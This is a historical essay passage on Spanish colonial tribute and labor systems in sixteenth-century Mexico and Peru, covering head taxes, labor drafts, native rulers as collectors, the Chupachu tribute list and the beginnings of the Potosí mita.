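In 1542 the Crown told officials to set tribute below what people had paid their own rulers before the conquest. This made Aztec tribute a legal ceiling, and it helps explain why the 1554 inquiry asked witnesses what towns had paid to Moctezuma. The ceiling was hard to apply because the painted lists that recorded imperial tribute mostly left out payments to local nobles, which were probably the larger part of what people paid. Witnesses also had reasons to remember selectively, since a lower past figure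 would help a town and a higher one would help its encomendero.

A tribute manuscript from Coyoacán, just south of Mexico City, shows payments in both coin and goods around the middle of the century. Its grid of lines sets out which native authority owed what to which Spanish judge, according to the Mapas Project's *Coyoacán, Códice Tributos de*. A tribute painter of Moctezuma's time would have understood the layout, but the goods were supplies for a Spanish household. One entry, which the Mapas Project's *tributes* decodes, consists of one and a half tomines (a tomín was an eighth of a peso), twenty cacao beans, a hen, two fanegas (about three bushels) of what was probably maize, fifteen bundles of firewood and fifteen of grass, presumably for horses.

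During the 1550s and 1560s, officials cut such lists down to maize and coin. Mexico City needed food, and the city's mint, which opened in 1536, had put more coin into circulation. Coin was also easier to audit. An official who received forty bags of dye had to store them and find a buyer, and could quietly sell them to a friend for too little. Some towns went on paying part of their tribute in cloth and cacao for longer, especially where these were local specialties.

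The simpler list changed who had to work for the tribute. Women wove most of the cloth, and a household could make it at home from cotton it grew or bought. To get coin, someone had to sell crops or cloth in a market, or work for wages. Even if a town owed the same value as before, the new form could be harder to pay. Getting coin would have been easier for households near a busy market than for those in remote districts, and some may have preferred it to months of weaving.

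### A fixed demand on a shrinking town

A written assessment partly protected a town from sudden new demands, but it also fixed the total tribute while people were dying. If the total stays the same, the average tribute per household doubles when the number of households falls by half and quadruples when it falls by three-quarters.

The high estimate for central Mexico is that the population fell by 90% over a century, or about 2.3% a year if the decline was steady. At that rate, a town that waited twenty years for a new assessment would lose about 37% of its households, and each remaining household would owe nearly 60% more to meet the same total. But many of the deaths came in the great epidemics of 1545–48 and 1576–81. An epidemic that killed a third of the households raised the burden on the others by half, long before an inspector could arrive.

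Towns petitioned for new counts, and officials often reduced the towns' assessments, so *T* fell as well, though usually late. The encomendero had every reason to delay a recount. The survivors' one advantage was more good land per household, but they needed people to plant it, and tribute and labor duties took up their time.

### Valderrama and the head tax

A tax per household seems to solve this problem. If each household owes *t*, a town of *N* households owes *tN*, and the collector bears the loss when people die. Officials had been moving toward such a charge for some years when Jerónimo de Valderrama, a royal inspector, arrived in New Spain in 1563 and imposed it much more widely.

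Valderrama wanted more revenue. He thought that native nobles and town governments collected far more from commoners than they passed on, and that too many people paid the king nothing. In the Valley of Mexico, the usual yearly charge became one peso and half a fanega of maize for each full tributary, typically a married man and his household. Widows and single adults generally paid half. Valderrama left New Spain in 1565, and his critics remembered him as the "afflicter of the Indians".

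The head tax protected survivors only if someone kept the count up to date. In practice a town owed the rate multiplied by the number of tributaries at the last count, and its officials had to make up any shortfall. Take a town of 1,000 households at one peso each, half of which then die:

| Method | Town owes | Each surviving household owes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed total of 1,000 pesos | 1,000 pesos | 2 pesos |
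| Head tax with a new count | 500 pesos | 1 peso |
| Head tax with the old count | 1,000 pesos | 2 pesos |

A head tax based on an old count works the same way as a fixed assessment. Recounts became more regular after the 1560s, so the reform probably helped some shrinking towns, even though Valderrama meant it to raise money.

He also tried to end exemptions from tribute. According to Alfani and Carballo, a mayeque under the Aztecs was a commoner who farmed a noble's land and paid rent to the noble but no tribute to the supreme ruler. Many nobles had kept such dependents off the Spanish tribute rolls, so Valderrama had these workers counted. Much of the native population of Mexico City also lost its exemption. These residents had supplied labor and materials for the capital instead of paying a regular money tribute. When officials imposed a money tribute in 1564, a crowd stoned the native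 governor's palace.

If a town owed a fixed total, ending an exemption would have lowered what everyone else paid. In a town of 1,000 households that owes 1,000 pesos, with 200 households exempt, the other 800 pay 1.25 pesos each, and taxing the 200 lowers the charge to one peso. Under a head tax of 1.25 pesos, the 800 still pay 1.25, the town's total rises to 1,250, and the Crown keeps the extra 250. The newly taxed mayeque was worse off unless his noble lowered the rent, in which case the noble lost income to the king. The head tax therefore reached the local nobles' share of the surplus, which the Triple Alliance had mostly left alone.

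### From coatequitl to the labor repartimiento

Commoners owed labor as well as tribute in goods. Under a rotating duty the Nahuas called coatequitl, the subdivisions of an altepetl took turns sending workers for public projects such as temples, dikes and causeways. Local overseers called out the men, often in groups of twenty or a hundred, and led them to the site.

In the first decades after the conquest, encomenderos used this duty to get workers for their own houses, farms and businesses. The Spanish also used it to rebuild Mexico City. In 1549 the Crown forbade encomenderos to take labor as part of their tribute. Spanish farmers and builders still wanted workers, and the number of native people was falling, so royal officials began to run a labor draft. The Spanish called it the labor repartimiento, or *cuatequil*, their version of the Nahuatl word.

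A Spanish employer applied to a distributing official for workers. The official set a weekly quota for each town in his district. The town's own officers decided whose turn it was and brought the men to an assembly point, usually on a Monday. The official then divided them among the employers, who had to pay a low fixed wage. Quotas were often 2 to 4 percent of a town's tribute payers, and could reach 10 percent at weeding and harvest. At 4 percent every week, with turns shared equally, each man served about two weeks a year. If officials kept the same number of workers after half the men had died, each survivor served about four weeks.

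The town still decided who went, which required local knowledge. The purpose of the work had changed more. A man who had once helped maintain a dike near his own fields might now weed a stranger's wheat in the season when his own maize needed weeding. He received a wage, which he had not under coatequitl, but it was usually lower than what employers offered free workers, which is why employers wanted the draft.

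The repartimiento declined as the population fell. After the epidemic of 1576–81, towns often could not fill their quotas, and farmers could not count on getting the workers they requested. Large estates hired people directly, offering better pay or wages in advance, and some workers moved onto the estates, partly to escape tribute and the draft. The viceroy abolished the draft for agriculture at the start of 1633, by which time many large landowners no longer needed it. The draft continued for some mines and for the huge drainage works that protected Mexico City from floods.

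### Continuity and burden

Charles Gibson and James Lockhart did the most to establish that Spanish rule in central Mexico relied on the altepetl. Gibson's *The Aztecs Under Spanish Rule* (1964) showed that encomiendas, parishes and tribute districts in the Valley of Mexico largely followed existing native units. Lockhart's *The Nahuas After the Conquest* (1992) extended the argument with Nahuatl records. It described the altepetl as a set of roughly equal parts that took turns at duties and each contributed a share. A new overlord could therefore use it without redesigning it. In Lockhart's view, the organization of Nahua society changed little before about 1550, despite conquest and epidemics.

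The Coyoacán records support this for the middle of the century. They include papers on don Juan de Guzmán, who was both tlatoani and governor there. In *Folio A*, Lockhart valued the records because their writers had adopted Spanish genres and concepts less fully than later writers did. People who still described their duties in their own terms had probably not yet had to reorganize those duties completely.

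Gibson did not think continuity made Spanish rule mild. He judged the "Black Legend", the tradition that stresses Spanish cruelty, crude but essentially accurate. Gibson and Lockhart differ in tone partly because they used different sources. Gibson relied heavily on Spanish administrative and court records, which contain many complaints because towns went to court when something had gone wrong. Lockhart used wills, land papers and council records, mostly by or for established members of the community. These are good evidence of how a town arranged its duties, but a household ruined by tribute was less likely to leave a will.

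It is hard to establish whether commoners paid more under the Spanish than before. The number of cloths in Aztec tribute is uncertain by a factor of twenty, and payments to local nobles are even less clear. The Spanish also ended some of the old demands, including military service for the Alliance and, from some provinces, children and young people for sacrifice. Alfani and Carballo estimate income per person at $690 before the conquest and cite a fall to about $400 in the early colonial period, which would put the average person at the subsistence level they use. But the two figures come from separate estimates, so the size of the drop is doubtful.

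Some of the extra burdens are clear even without a total. After deaths in a community, a fixed assessment fell more heavily on each surviving household until it was revised. By the 1560s, people whom the Aztecs had not taxed directly had to pay the Spanish king. The labor draft also sent men to private Spanish farms, often when they were most needed at home. Lockhart is persuasive about how tribute was organized, at least for the first generation, but Gibson's harsher judgment of its weight seems closer to the truth for most of the sixteenth century, especially in the years after an epidemic, when the old quotas still applied.

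## Native rulers as tax collectors and town officials

Whether a town owed a fixed total or a charge on each household, the Spanish left native people to collect it. The Spanish lacked the languages and local knowledge to do it themselves. They could frighten individual farmers into working but could not watch every farmer in a district, and keeping soldiers in each village would have cost more than most villages paid. The tlatoani in Mexico and the kuraka in Peru could usually get people to work without soldiers.

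Garfias and Sellars explain in *From Conquest to Centralization* that the Crown could govern Mexico with a minimal administration because encomenderos knew more about their holdings than royal officials did. An encomendero must have learned much of this from the native ruler he dealt with. Information about a household therefore passed through at least two people with reasons to alter it before it reached the king.

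### What the rulers received and what they owed

The Spanish usually confirmed a cooperative ruler in office, as the Aztecs and Incas had done before them. According to *Unequal Burden* (Guardado, 2024), King Philip II recognized in 1557 that lords from before the conquest could keep their privileges and pass them on, provided they became Christians and vassals of the Crown. These lords paid no head tax and were exempt from the labor draft. In 1697 Charles II made the native nobility legally equal to the Spanish nobility. The Crown also ordered schools for the lords' children, which Jesuits often ran.

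A ruler could also still require some labor from his people, who farmed his fields and served in his house, although in Mexico Spanish officials often replaced part of this labor with a salary from town funds. He could call himself "don", which many Spaniards could not. If a relative or neighbor challenged his title, he could defend it before a Spanish judge.

In return, he had to deliver the tribute on time and send workers when the Spanish asked for them, later including men for the mines. During the conquest he often had to supply soldiers too. He was personally liable for shortfalls. When rulers and town officers fell behind, Spanish officials jailed them and seized their property. If some of his people had died or run away, he could press the others harder, pay the difference himself, or go to jail while he petitioned for a new count.

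A dispute over a church bell shows how far this liability could extend. Lockhart (1992), in *Complex Municipalities*, describes a case from Tulancingo, a town northeast of Mexico City whose two halves, Tlatocan and Tlaixpan, each had a native government. In 1582 the halves agreed to split the cost of the bell, and officials from Tlatocan borrowed 100 pesos from a local Spaniard. Tlatocan repaid its 50 pesos, but Tlaixpan did not repay its share. Two and a half years later the lender sued Tlatocan, and the Spanish district magistrate jailed several of its officials. Tlaixpan then admitted that it owed the money, but the magistrate kept the Tlatocan officials in jail and jailed some Tlaixpan officials too.

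Moctezuma's heirs had an easier position. Cortés had granted encomiendas to two of Moctezuma's daughters, Tacuba (the Spanish name for Tlacopan) to Isabel and Ecatepec to Leonor. Both married Spaniards, so the income passed to increasingly Spanish families. Guardado notes that the royal families of Mexico and Peru also received Spanish noble titles and exemption from important taxes. Some of Moctezuma's descendants drew pensions from the Mexican government into the 1930s. The Spanish could be this generous because they no longer needed anyone to run the empire, and a family living on a royal grant had good reason not to try to restore it.

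### Mexico: from tlatoani to governor

At first the Spanish dealt with the tlatoani as a hereditary lord. Lockhart's *Postconquest Nahua Society and Concepts Viewed Through Nahuatl Writings* finds that he kept his full traditional powers until about the 1540s. The Spanish then introduced the office of governor. In principle a town elected its governor and the authorities could remove him, but in many places the tlatoani became the first governor, often for life.

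In Tulancingo, the offices of ruler and governor became separate over three generations. Don Julián de San Francisco was tlatoani (ruler) of the Tlatocan half for more than thirty years in the mid-sixteenth century, and witnesses later called him both cacique and governor. His son, don Miguel Alejandrino, also held both positions. His grandson, don Diego, had inherited the rulership by 1579 but did not become governor immediately. In the 1580s the governorship changed hands frequently among men who were not rulers. Don Diego served as a town judge in 1587 and seems to have become governor by 1590. Lockhart thinks this was typical, and that members of the ruling family were still very likely to become governor but no longer certain to.

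Mexico City's native government changed more suddenly. In 1564, after officials imposed the money tribute, a crowd stoned the palace of the governor, who belonged to the old Mexica dynasty. He died the following year, and the Spanish then brought in governors from other towns.

Separating the office of governor from that of the tlatoani, the hereditary ruler, gave the Spanish more control over who held power, because the viceroy had to confirm each governor. The separation also gave ambitious nobles outside the ruling line a reason to support the new system.

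These nobles filled the cabildo, or town council, which the Spanish introduced alongside the governorship. It had alcaldes, who acted as judges, and regidores, or councilmen. The best records of a cabildo come from Tlaxcala, the Spaniards' great ally, which consisted of four city-states, each with its own tlatoani. According to Lockhart, the Spanish apparently designed Tlaxcala's first town government without understanding this structure, and the result was internal strife. After a reorganization in 1545, each city-state supplied one alcalde and three regidores, and its tlatoani had a permanent seat on the council. The governorship rotated among the four city-states, but no tlatoani could hold it.

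Tlaxcala applied the rule of four to almost everything. The city treasury was a single chest with four separate funds. Market supervisors, notaries and work parties rotated by city-state, and a delegation to Spain in 1562 had one member from each. This was cumbersome, and the council kept switching between having fewer officials, who could coordinate better, and having enough to satisfy all four city-states. But Lockhart argues that the system got work done because people obeyed officials from their own unit.

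Below the council, tribute collection could look much less Spanish. Records from Tlaixpan name ten collectors between 1567 and 1571. Nine had native surnames, most of which were titles ending in *teuctli*, "lord". None is known to have reached the council. They were probably minor lords of the town's subdivisions, collecting from people who had long been under their authority.

### Double mistaken identity

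Spaniards and Nahuas could both see something familiar in a native town council. Lockhart uses the term "Double Mistaken Identity" for this situation, in which each side assumed that a shared institution worked as it did in its own tradition and didn't realize how differently the other understood it. In his words, the Nahuas "accepted the new in order to remain the same", while the Spanish generally took a new title as proof that the job had changed.

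Lockhart's comparisons of Spanish and Nahua councils show how much the same titles could conceal:

| | Spanish town council | Nahua town council |
|---|---|---|
| Whom a member represented | His family and its followers | His subdivision of the altepetl |
| Higher-ranking office | Regidor, in many ways | Alcalde |
| Lower town officials | Commoners who could not expect to join the council | In Tlaxcala, nobles, a few of whom rose to the council |
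| Boundary of the council | A distinct body | Merged into the wider group of leading men and former officials |

A Nahua governor might also go by the title "tlatoani" even if he did not belong to the dynasty. In the small settlement of San Miguel Tocuillan, a woman named Ana wanted land for a house. Her brother, a council member, fetched his colleagues while she prepared tortillas and pulque, an alcoholic drink made from maguey juice. They ate, drank and talked before she asked the council for the land, then measured out the plot and gave speeches. A Spaniard would have recognized the officials' titles and the patron saint to whom Ana promised candles and incense. But before the conquest, too, a land transfer had needed a feast to be legitimate, and the council regarded the land as the saint's, much as an earlier generation had regarded it as the local god's.

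Misunderstandings like these were harmless as long as the tribute arrived. They caused trouble when Spaniards acted on their own ideas of how a town worked, as the designers of Tlaxcala's first council did. The Tulancingo magistrate may have made the same mistake when he held one half of the town responsible for the other's debt, although Lockhart suggests he might have known about the division and thought the halves should be jointly responsible.

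The Spanish were not entirely mistaken. Lockhart himself says that they set up encomiendas and parishes with native structures in mind, because they had no other choice, and that similar attempts failed where nothing like the altepetl existed. His sources show what Nahuas thought much more clearly than what Spanish officials thought. Some officials may have known that a council was unusual and not cared.

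After about 1650, regidores lost importance or disappeared in most towns, and former officeholders made the main decisions together with the governor, alcaldes and church steward. Many large city-states broke up as their subdivisions campaigned for independence. The Spanish form of government helped them, because a subdivision could ask for its own council without having a hereditary ruler.

### The client Incas

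In Peru the Spanish also tried to rule through Inca emperors. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro recognized another son of Huayna Capac as emperor. That son soon died, and Pizarro installed a third, Manco, in Cuzco at the end of 1533. Manco's rivals in the civil war had treated his side of the family brutally, so he had his own reasons to welcome the Spaniards.

The alliance lasted just over two years. Pizarro's brothers demanded more gold from Manco, imprisoned him and humiliated him. He escaped in 1536, raised an enormous army and besieged Cuzco for months. When the siege failed, he withdrew to Vilcabamba, where he and his successors kept an independent court. His revolt shows that an Inca could still call people to war from many provinces four years after Atahualpa's capture. The imperial administration was disappearing, but royal ancestry apparently still gave a man some of its authority.

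Diego de Almagro, Pizarro's former partner, made Manco's half-brother Paullu the new Inca in 1537. Paullu had accompanied Almagro on an expedition to Chile, and he proved a much more reliable client than Manco. When the Pizarros defeated Almagro, Paullu changed sides. He provided native troops, accepted baptism, and lived in Cuzco with an encomienda and a coat of arms until he died in 1549.

The surviving Inca account of these events comes from Manco's son Titu Cusi, who ruled in Vilcabamba. Gillen (2013) reads it as his attempt to negotiate his way back into power. If so, portraying Manco as generous and betrayed by the Spaniards also helped Titu Cusi argue that they owed him something.

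After Paullu, the Spanish never again governed Peru through a single Inca, and they probably had little reason to. Tribute and labor came through the kurakas, and a kuraka with a few hundred households was much less dangerous than a ruler who could summon an army.

### Alliances in Huamanga and their breakdown

Many Andean communities chose to help the Spanish in the first decades. In *El Taki Onqoy y la sociedad andina* (Stern, 1982), the historian Steve Stern argues that local societies in Huamanga, a highland region on the route from Lima to Potosí, made these alliances for their own traditional purposes. They wanted autonomy from Cuzco, economic self-sufficiency, and an advantage over rival communities. An alliance with an encomendero could bring all three, at least for a while.

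The encomenderos also wanted good relations with the kurakas. Stern's book *Peru's Indian Peoples and the Challenge of Spanish Conquest* (1982) describes encomenderos giving kurakas land to secure their help. The Spanish were still few, and a kuraka who felt cheated could send fewer workers or none.

The alliances broke down in the 1560s. The Spanish had found gold, silver and mercury in the region, and they demanded large numbers of workers for the new mines. A community that had expected to exchange favors with one encomendero now faced open-ended demands from colonists as a group. In Stern's account, the Spanish were turning their allies from different ethnic groups into a single caste of "Indians", whose past loyalty made little difference.

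In 1564 a priest named Luis de Olivera reported a religious movement called Taki Onqoy, or "dancing sickness". Its preachers trembled and danced as the *huacas*, the local gods, possessed them. They said the *huacas* would soon defeat the Christian God and kill the Spaniards with disease. To survive, they said, Andeans had to stop paying tribute, refuse labor drafts, stay out of churches and give up Spanish food and clothing. The great gods of the Inca state had no leading part, so the movement was hardly an attempt to restore the empire.

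Some preachers scolded kurakas who used Christian names or wore Spanish shirts and hats. Yet kurakas also joined the movement or allowed it to spread, which alarmed the Spanish because they relied on these men to deal with the communities. Stern reports Spanish claims of 8,000 active participants in an area with at most 150,000 people. The figure comes from the cleric Cristóbal de Albornoz's campaign against the movement. He later used his success to seek promotion, so he had a reason to exaggerate the danger. Even a smaller movement would suggest that people had begun to see cooperation with the Spanish as the cause of their troubles.

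### Lawsuits, hidden taxpayers and a bid for Peru

Native rulers more often resisted the Spanish through Spanish institutions than by seeking a complete break with them, as Taki Onqoy did. Huexotzinco's case against the judges of the Audiencia was an early example. According to Stern, communities in Huamanga sued so persistently to revise their tribute obligations that they weakened the labor draft and contributed to labor shortages at the mines. Andean lords also brought khipu records to court as evidence.

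In Mexico, litigation became a normal part of town business. In 1592 the Crown established a special court for native cases and funded it with a small annual charge on each tributary. Tlaxcala paid its officials a daily allowance when they traveled to Mexico City to see the viceroy or pursue a lawsuit. Tlaixpan's tribute collectors gathered money and food for similar trips, so commoners bore much of the cost. Commoners also paid when their leaders traveled to be confirmed in office.

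Courts also brought the Spanish further into community life. Stern found that native people in Huamanga used Spanish courts against one another, in disputes they might once have settled among themselves. Someone who lost an argument at home could appeal to a Spanish judge, and his opponent then had to do the same.

A ruler could leave households off the list when an official came to count them, which cost less than going to court. Suppose a town has 500 households, the official counts 400, and the head tax is one peso per household. The town then owes 400 pesos. If the ruler divides this among all 500 households, each pays four-fifths of a peso. If he collects a full peso from each, he keeps 100 pesos for himself. Spanish records show the same false count either way, so we cannot tell whether rulers were protecting or exploiting taxpayers from evidence that they hid them.

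The kurakas' boldest move was trying to buy out the encomiendas. In 1554 Peru's encomenderos sent a representative, Antonio de Ribera, to Spain to offer 7.6 million pesos for the right to pass on their encomiendas forever and to appoint judges over the people in them. This would have bypassed both the kurakas and royal officials. With the help of sympathetic clergy, a group of kurakas offered the king 100,000 pesos more than the encomenderos had, asking him to abolish the encomiendas and recognize the kurakas as the lords of Peru. One of their representatives was a son of Jerónimo Guacrapáucar, a kuraka of Jauja whose people had been early Spanish allies.

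Probably neither side had the money, and the king accepted neither offer. In the 1560s, encomenderos accused the lords of Jauja of planning a revolt and moved against them. The kurakas had known that the king needed money and feared the encomenderos, and had offered to do directly for him what they already did for the encomenderos. Their bid would have reduced Spanish control of the countryside, but it would also have left commoners paying tribute to the same native lords.

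### Collaboration and defense of the community

Stern's book makes a strong case that native elites helped sustain colonial rule. Its chapter on them is titled "Tragedy of Success" because individuals who succeeded in Spanish markets and adopted Spanish ways drew apart from their poorer relatives and weakened the ayllu. Kurakas also belonged to what Stern calls "power groups", local networks of officials, priests, merchants and encomenderos who cooperated to profit from native labor. Stern worked in fifteen archives and assembled figures on debts, wages and labor contracts, so his case does not depend only on Spanish complaints about greedy lords.

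Guardado adds that the tax system favored people near the top of native society. Kurakas and nobles were exempt from the mining draft, and kurakas chose who went, so the burden fell mainly on people of lower status. In baptism records from the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, surnames of the Inca nobility were more common in areas subject to the draft, which is consistent with nobles having escaped it. But surnames are imperfect evidence of descent. One official in Tlaxcala changed his native surname to a religious one and then to a Spanish one as his career advanced, and ambitious people in Peru may have changed theirs too.

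Gill objects that Stern is too ready to vilify the native elites. He would have liked a comparison with the Inca conquests, when communities may have produced similar upwardly mobile allies of the new rulers. He also points to Tristan Platt's work on Bolivia, where ayllus remained important social and political institutions until at least the late nineteenth century, so even if collaboration destroyed the ayllu in Huamanga, it did not do so everywhere.

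Rulers sometimes took risks to resist Spanish demands. The governor and four tlatoque of Tlaxcala decided among themselves to defy the Spanish corregidor over tribute collection. Lawsuits could lower what everyone in a community owed, including the poorest. Lockhart's Nahuatl records also describe councils that spent most of their time on their own towns' affairs, which suggests they were more than agents of the Spanish.

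The two readings are easier to reconcile if we separate how much a community owed from how its leaders divided the burden. A ruler gained from a lower total whether or not he cared about his people, because he was liable for shortfalls and lived partly on their labor. He could fight in court for a smaller quota and then excuse his relatives from helping to fill it. I expect many rulers did both, and the evidence of lawsuits and unequal labor drafts fits this better than the view of rulers as either loyal protectors or simple collaborators.

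### How the kurakas lost their authority

A kuraka's authority had rested partly on the food, beer and feasts he gave people in return for their work. After the conquest he had to collect more from them and had less to give. The population decline left fewer people to farm the fields that supplied his feasts.

Spanish recognition also changed who could become a kuraka. Andean communities had often chosen the most capable of several eligible relatives, while Spanish judges tended to favor the eldest son. Officials also installed men with weak claims because they were useful. In *«Hacéis caciques aunque sea de un palo...»* (roughly, "You make caciques even out of a stick"), Arana Bustamante examines these "illegitimate" kurakas in the period up to about 1615. He distinguishes Andean ideas of legitimacy from the colonial system's redefinition of it, and argues that the illegitimate kurakas profoundly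 affected Andean society. Kurakas appointed by the Spanish had less to fear from displeasing their own people than from displeasing the Spanish, who could remove them.

Some kurakas continued to speak for native people as a whole. Before 1664 Antonio Collatopa, a lord from Cajamarca, wrote a protest to the king about abuses by corregidores and parish priests, and apparently had it printed in Madrid. In 1666 and 1667 a group of caciques planned a general revolt that would begin by setting fire to Lima, but one of the plotters betrayed it.

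In the eighteenth century, corregidores forced native households to buy mules, cloth and other goods at inflated prices, and they made kurakas help distribute the goods and collect the debts. This put the kurakas in an even worse position, because they angered their communities if they cooperated and risked losing their office if they refused. Around La Paz, communities increasingly sued their own kurakas or tried to drive them out.

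José Gabriel Condorcanqui, a kuraka of three villages south of Cuzco, had spent years petitioning the courts to recognize his descent from Túpac Amaru, the last Inca of Vilcabamba, and asking officials to excuse his people from the Potosí mita. In November 1780 he seized and hanged the local corregidor and, as Túpac Amaru II, began the largest revolt against Spanish rule in the Andes. Many other kurakas fought against him, including Mateo Pumacahua, the lord of Chinchero, who led native troops for the Crown. The Spanish executed Túpac Amaru II in 1781, but fighting continued in parts of the Andes until 1783.

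The judge who sentenced him also ordered an end to the hereditary office of kuraka. The Crown applied the order unevenly. It let many loyal lords keep their positions, but it refused to recognize the heirs of rebels and increasingly gave tribute collection to appointed collectors and village mayors. Some of the new collectors were not native. By 1825, when Simón Bolívar abolished noble titles in Peru and Bolivia, many communities already paid tribute through someone other than a hereditary lord.

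## From the Inca labor draft to the Potosí mita

The heaviest demand that Spanish officials passed down to the kurakas was for mine workers. From 1573 the colonial government of Peru drafted thousands of men a year to mine and refine silver at Potosí. They served in turns, as their parents and grandparents had served the Inca ruler, and the Spanish kept the Quechua word for a turn. The two systems had less in common than the shared name suggests, and historians often distinguish them by writing mit'a for the Inca one and mita for the Spanish one.

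### How the Inca state divided up the work

An Inca governor could call up a work party without knowing anyone in it. *Information Control in the Palace of Puruchuco* (Urton and Brezine, 2007) describes how orders probably moved down through the decimal units. A demand on 1,000 taxpaying households was split between two groups of 500, then among five groups of 100 within each. Reports of completed work went back up the same way, and the accountants at each level added up the totals from below.

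Suppose a governor wanted 50 men from a unit of 1,000 households to repair a bridge. Each half of the unit owed 25 men, and each group of 100 households owed five. The lord of each hundred then picked the five households whose turn it was. If later orders were the same size and he kept strictly to the rotation, each household would send someone once every twenty orders.

In practice, rotations were less regular, because local officials had to fit Inca orders around work their neighbors already had to do, as Covey and Dalton point out. The orders also changed from year to year. Lords of the Lupaca, a herding people on Lake Titicaca, said in 1567 that the Inca ruler had made personal requests, which it would have been unwise to refuse, instead of setting a fixed annual payment.

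The feasts that repaid people for their work took place at provincial centers such as Huánuco Pampa, a city of nearly 4,000 stone buildings in the central highlands. People lived in only a few of its compounds all year, but its plaza could hold tens of thousands. Households from the surrounding valleys came for official reviews and festivals. Some had carried maize there on a seven-day journey, so much of what the guests ate and drank probably came from fields they had farmed for the state.

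### The Chupachu list of 1549

The clearest numbers for this system come from the Chupachu, who lived in the Huallaga valley, on the eastern side of the Andes in central Peru. The Spanish conquered the valley only in 1542, and in 1549 Spanish inspectors asked the Chupachu what they had owed the Inca. An Andean read the answer from the knotted cords of a khipu, and a Spanish scribe wrote it down. World History Commons' English version, *Report from the General Inspection of the Chupaychu*, has 26 entries, one for each cord. The Incas had counted the Chupachu as 4,000 households.

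| Work owed to the Inca | People assigned |
|---|---|
| Building walls and planting fields in Cuzco | 800 |
| Attending the ruler, hunting with him, and guarding his women, his weapons and the bodies of two dead rulers | 410 |
| Guarding Chachapoya and Quito, and going to war with the ruler | 900 |
| Making cloth, featherwork, dyes, sandals, wooden vessels and pots; gathering honey and salt | 800 |
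| Herding, guarding maize fields, growing coca and hot peppers | 380 |
| Guarding a way station and carrying loads | 148 |
| Planting and other work inside their own territory | 500 |
| **Total** | **3,938** |

Urton and Brezine cite Catherine Julien's finding that Inca accountants set the Chupachu's tasks as percentages of 4,000. Sixteen of the 26 entries are whole percentages, including the 40 potters (1 percent) and the 400 weavers (10 percent). In decimal units, 40 potters would mean one from each hundred households. A few entries are less tidy, such as the 68 guards at the way station.

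The total is less certain than it looks. Covey and Dalton's table lists 20 households for featherwork, while the World History Commons translation lists 120 people. The translation has no entry for miners, but a Chupachu lord, don Diego Xagua, testified in 1562 that the Inca had specified how many people had to mine gold and silver. The number of salt workers also varied between 45 and 60.

The total nearly equals the number of households, so nearly every household probably had an assigned duty. The Chupachu can't have worked for the Inca all the time, because they also had to feed themselves. Some duties were probably far heavier than others. The list describes the builders in Cuzco and the ruler's attendants as full-time, but an army or a line of porters would have needed people only on some occasions.

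Many of these duties were also far from home, although Abad and Maurer describe the mit'a as mostly local. About 1,500 of the Chupachu, nearly two-fifths, worked in Cuzco, attended living or dead rulers, or guarded Chachapoya and Quito, not counting the 500 who went to war. Covey and Dalton explain that the Incas had permanently moved hundreds of Chupachu households to the Cuzco region. Some historians would class these people as resettled colonists or royal servants rather than mit'a workers, which makes the mit'a look milder. But the Chupachu counted them among their obligations, and they had to replace any of the builders in Cuzco who died.

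Army service could be deadly. An elderly Lupaca lord recalled that his people had sent 5,000 soldiers to the northern frontier and that only 1,000 came back.

The Chupachu list probably does come from Inca accounts, though a record of heavy Inca demands may have suited the Spanish. In the early 1550s the future Philip II sent questionnaires to prominent Spaniards in Peru about what people had owed the Inca. Covey and Dalton argue that he wanted a precedent that would make his own demands seem moderate. Still, anyone inventing such a record for the Spanish would have had little reason to work in percentages of 4,000.

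### Potosí before the draft

For forty years after the Spanish captured Atahualpa, nobody in Peru ran a labor draft on the Inca scale. Each encomendero took workers from his own communities. Around 1550, officials introduced tribute lists, which named goods such as maize, eggs and charcoal.

The Spanish learned of the silver at Potosí in 1545. It lay in a cold, dry district more than 13,000 feet above sea level, where little food grew. Some encomenderos sent Andeans to mine there, and other Andeans came on their own. At first, native smelters refined much of the silver in small wind-blown furnaces, which worked well with the richest ore. By the 1560s the miners had used up much of that ore, and output was falling.

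*Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes* attributes Potosí's rise as a great mining center to the organization of labor, better technology, and a supply of mercury. At the height of the boom that followed, the mountain produced 90 percent of the silver in the viceroyalty of Peru. In the new refining process, workers crushed the ore, mixed it with mercury, which combines with silver, and heated the mixture to drive off the mercury. This made poorer ore worth mining, but workers had to dig, carry and crush much more rock for each pound of silver.

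The mercury came from Huancavelica, in the central highlands, where the work was extremely dangerous. Abad and Maurer list insanity as a common side effect. They add that mercury miners lacked silver miners' chances to pilfer, so the job was hard to fill even compared with other mining jobs.

Few people would do this work for the wages mine owners wanted to pay. In northern Mexico, owners in the same position had to compete for free laborers, often by giving them a share of the ore. Abad and Maurer think the Crown could have let Peru's mine owners adapt the same way. But higher labor costs might have reduced silver production, and the Crown took a fifth of the silver.

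### Toledo's inspection and the new towns

Francisco de Toledo, who arrived as viceroy in 1569, wanted more silver and more direct control over the people who would produce it. Between 1570 and 1575 he and his inspectors carried out a general inspection of the viceroyalty. They counted the men who owed tribute, set new amounts, and ordered people to move into towns.

Toledo rejected Inca precedent when it protected native lords. Covey and Dalton describe his visit in 1570 to the Mantaro valley, home of the Wanka, who had been early allies of the Spanish. The Wanka lords brought legal papers that they said confirmed their rights. Toledo took the papers, burned most of them in public, and gathered lesser village leaders and commoners, who swore that the lords owed their power to Inca tyranny. This testimony gave the Spanish Crown a reason not to honor the lords' privileges. Yet within three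 years Toledo was using an Inca method to supply the mines with workers.

The Spanish moved more than a million people into new towns, or reducciones, each with a grid of streets around a plaza and a church. *The arm of history is long, but not always strong* (Abad and Maurer, 2025) reports that the inspection identified 585 native settlements in what is now Peru.

The Chupachu show how large a change this could be. In 1549 inspectors visited more than 140 Chupachu settlements. Only one had more than 100 houses, and most had fewer than 20.

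An official could count people much faster in one town than in dozens of hamlets, and more easily notice who was missing. A priest could also reach everyone. The residents had less to gain. Highland families often farmed at several elevations, partly to grow different crops, and moving to town could put some of their fields out of reach. Crowding also made epidemics worse. Native leaders offered Toledo 800,000 pesos to give up the resettlement, but he refused. Many people later drifted back to their old homes.

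The new tribute lists required silver and a few staples, such as maize, potatoes and llamas. As with the coin tribute in Mexico, some people would have had to look for paid work to get the silver, perhaps in the mines, even if they were never drafted for labor.

### The draft of 1573

Toledo introduced the Potosí mita in 1573, without waiting for the Crown's approval. It covered sixteen highland provinces between Potosí and the Cuzco region, while fourteen others stayed exempt. One-seventh of the men aged 18 to 50 had to serve each year, a contingent of about 13,500, which implies that about 94,500 men were liable. According to Abad and Maurer, a community's obligation depended on its size, its distance from the mines, its history before the conquest, and its arrangements with local Spanish officials.

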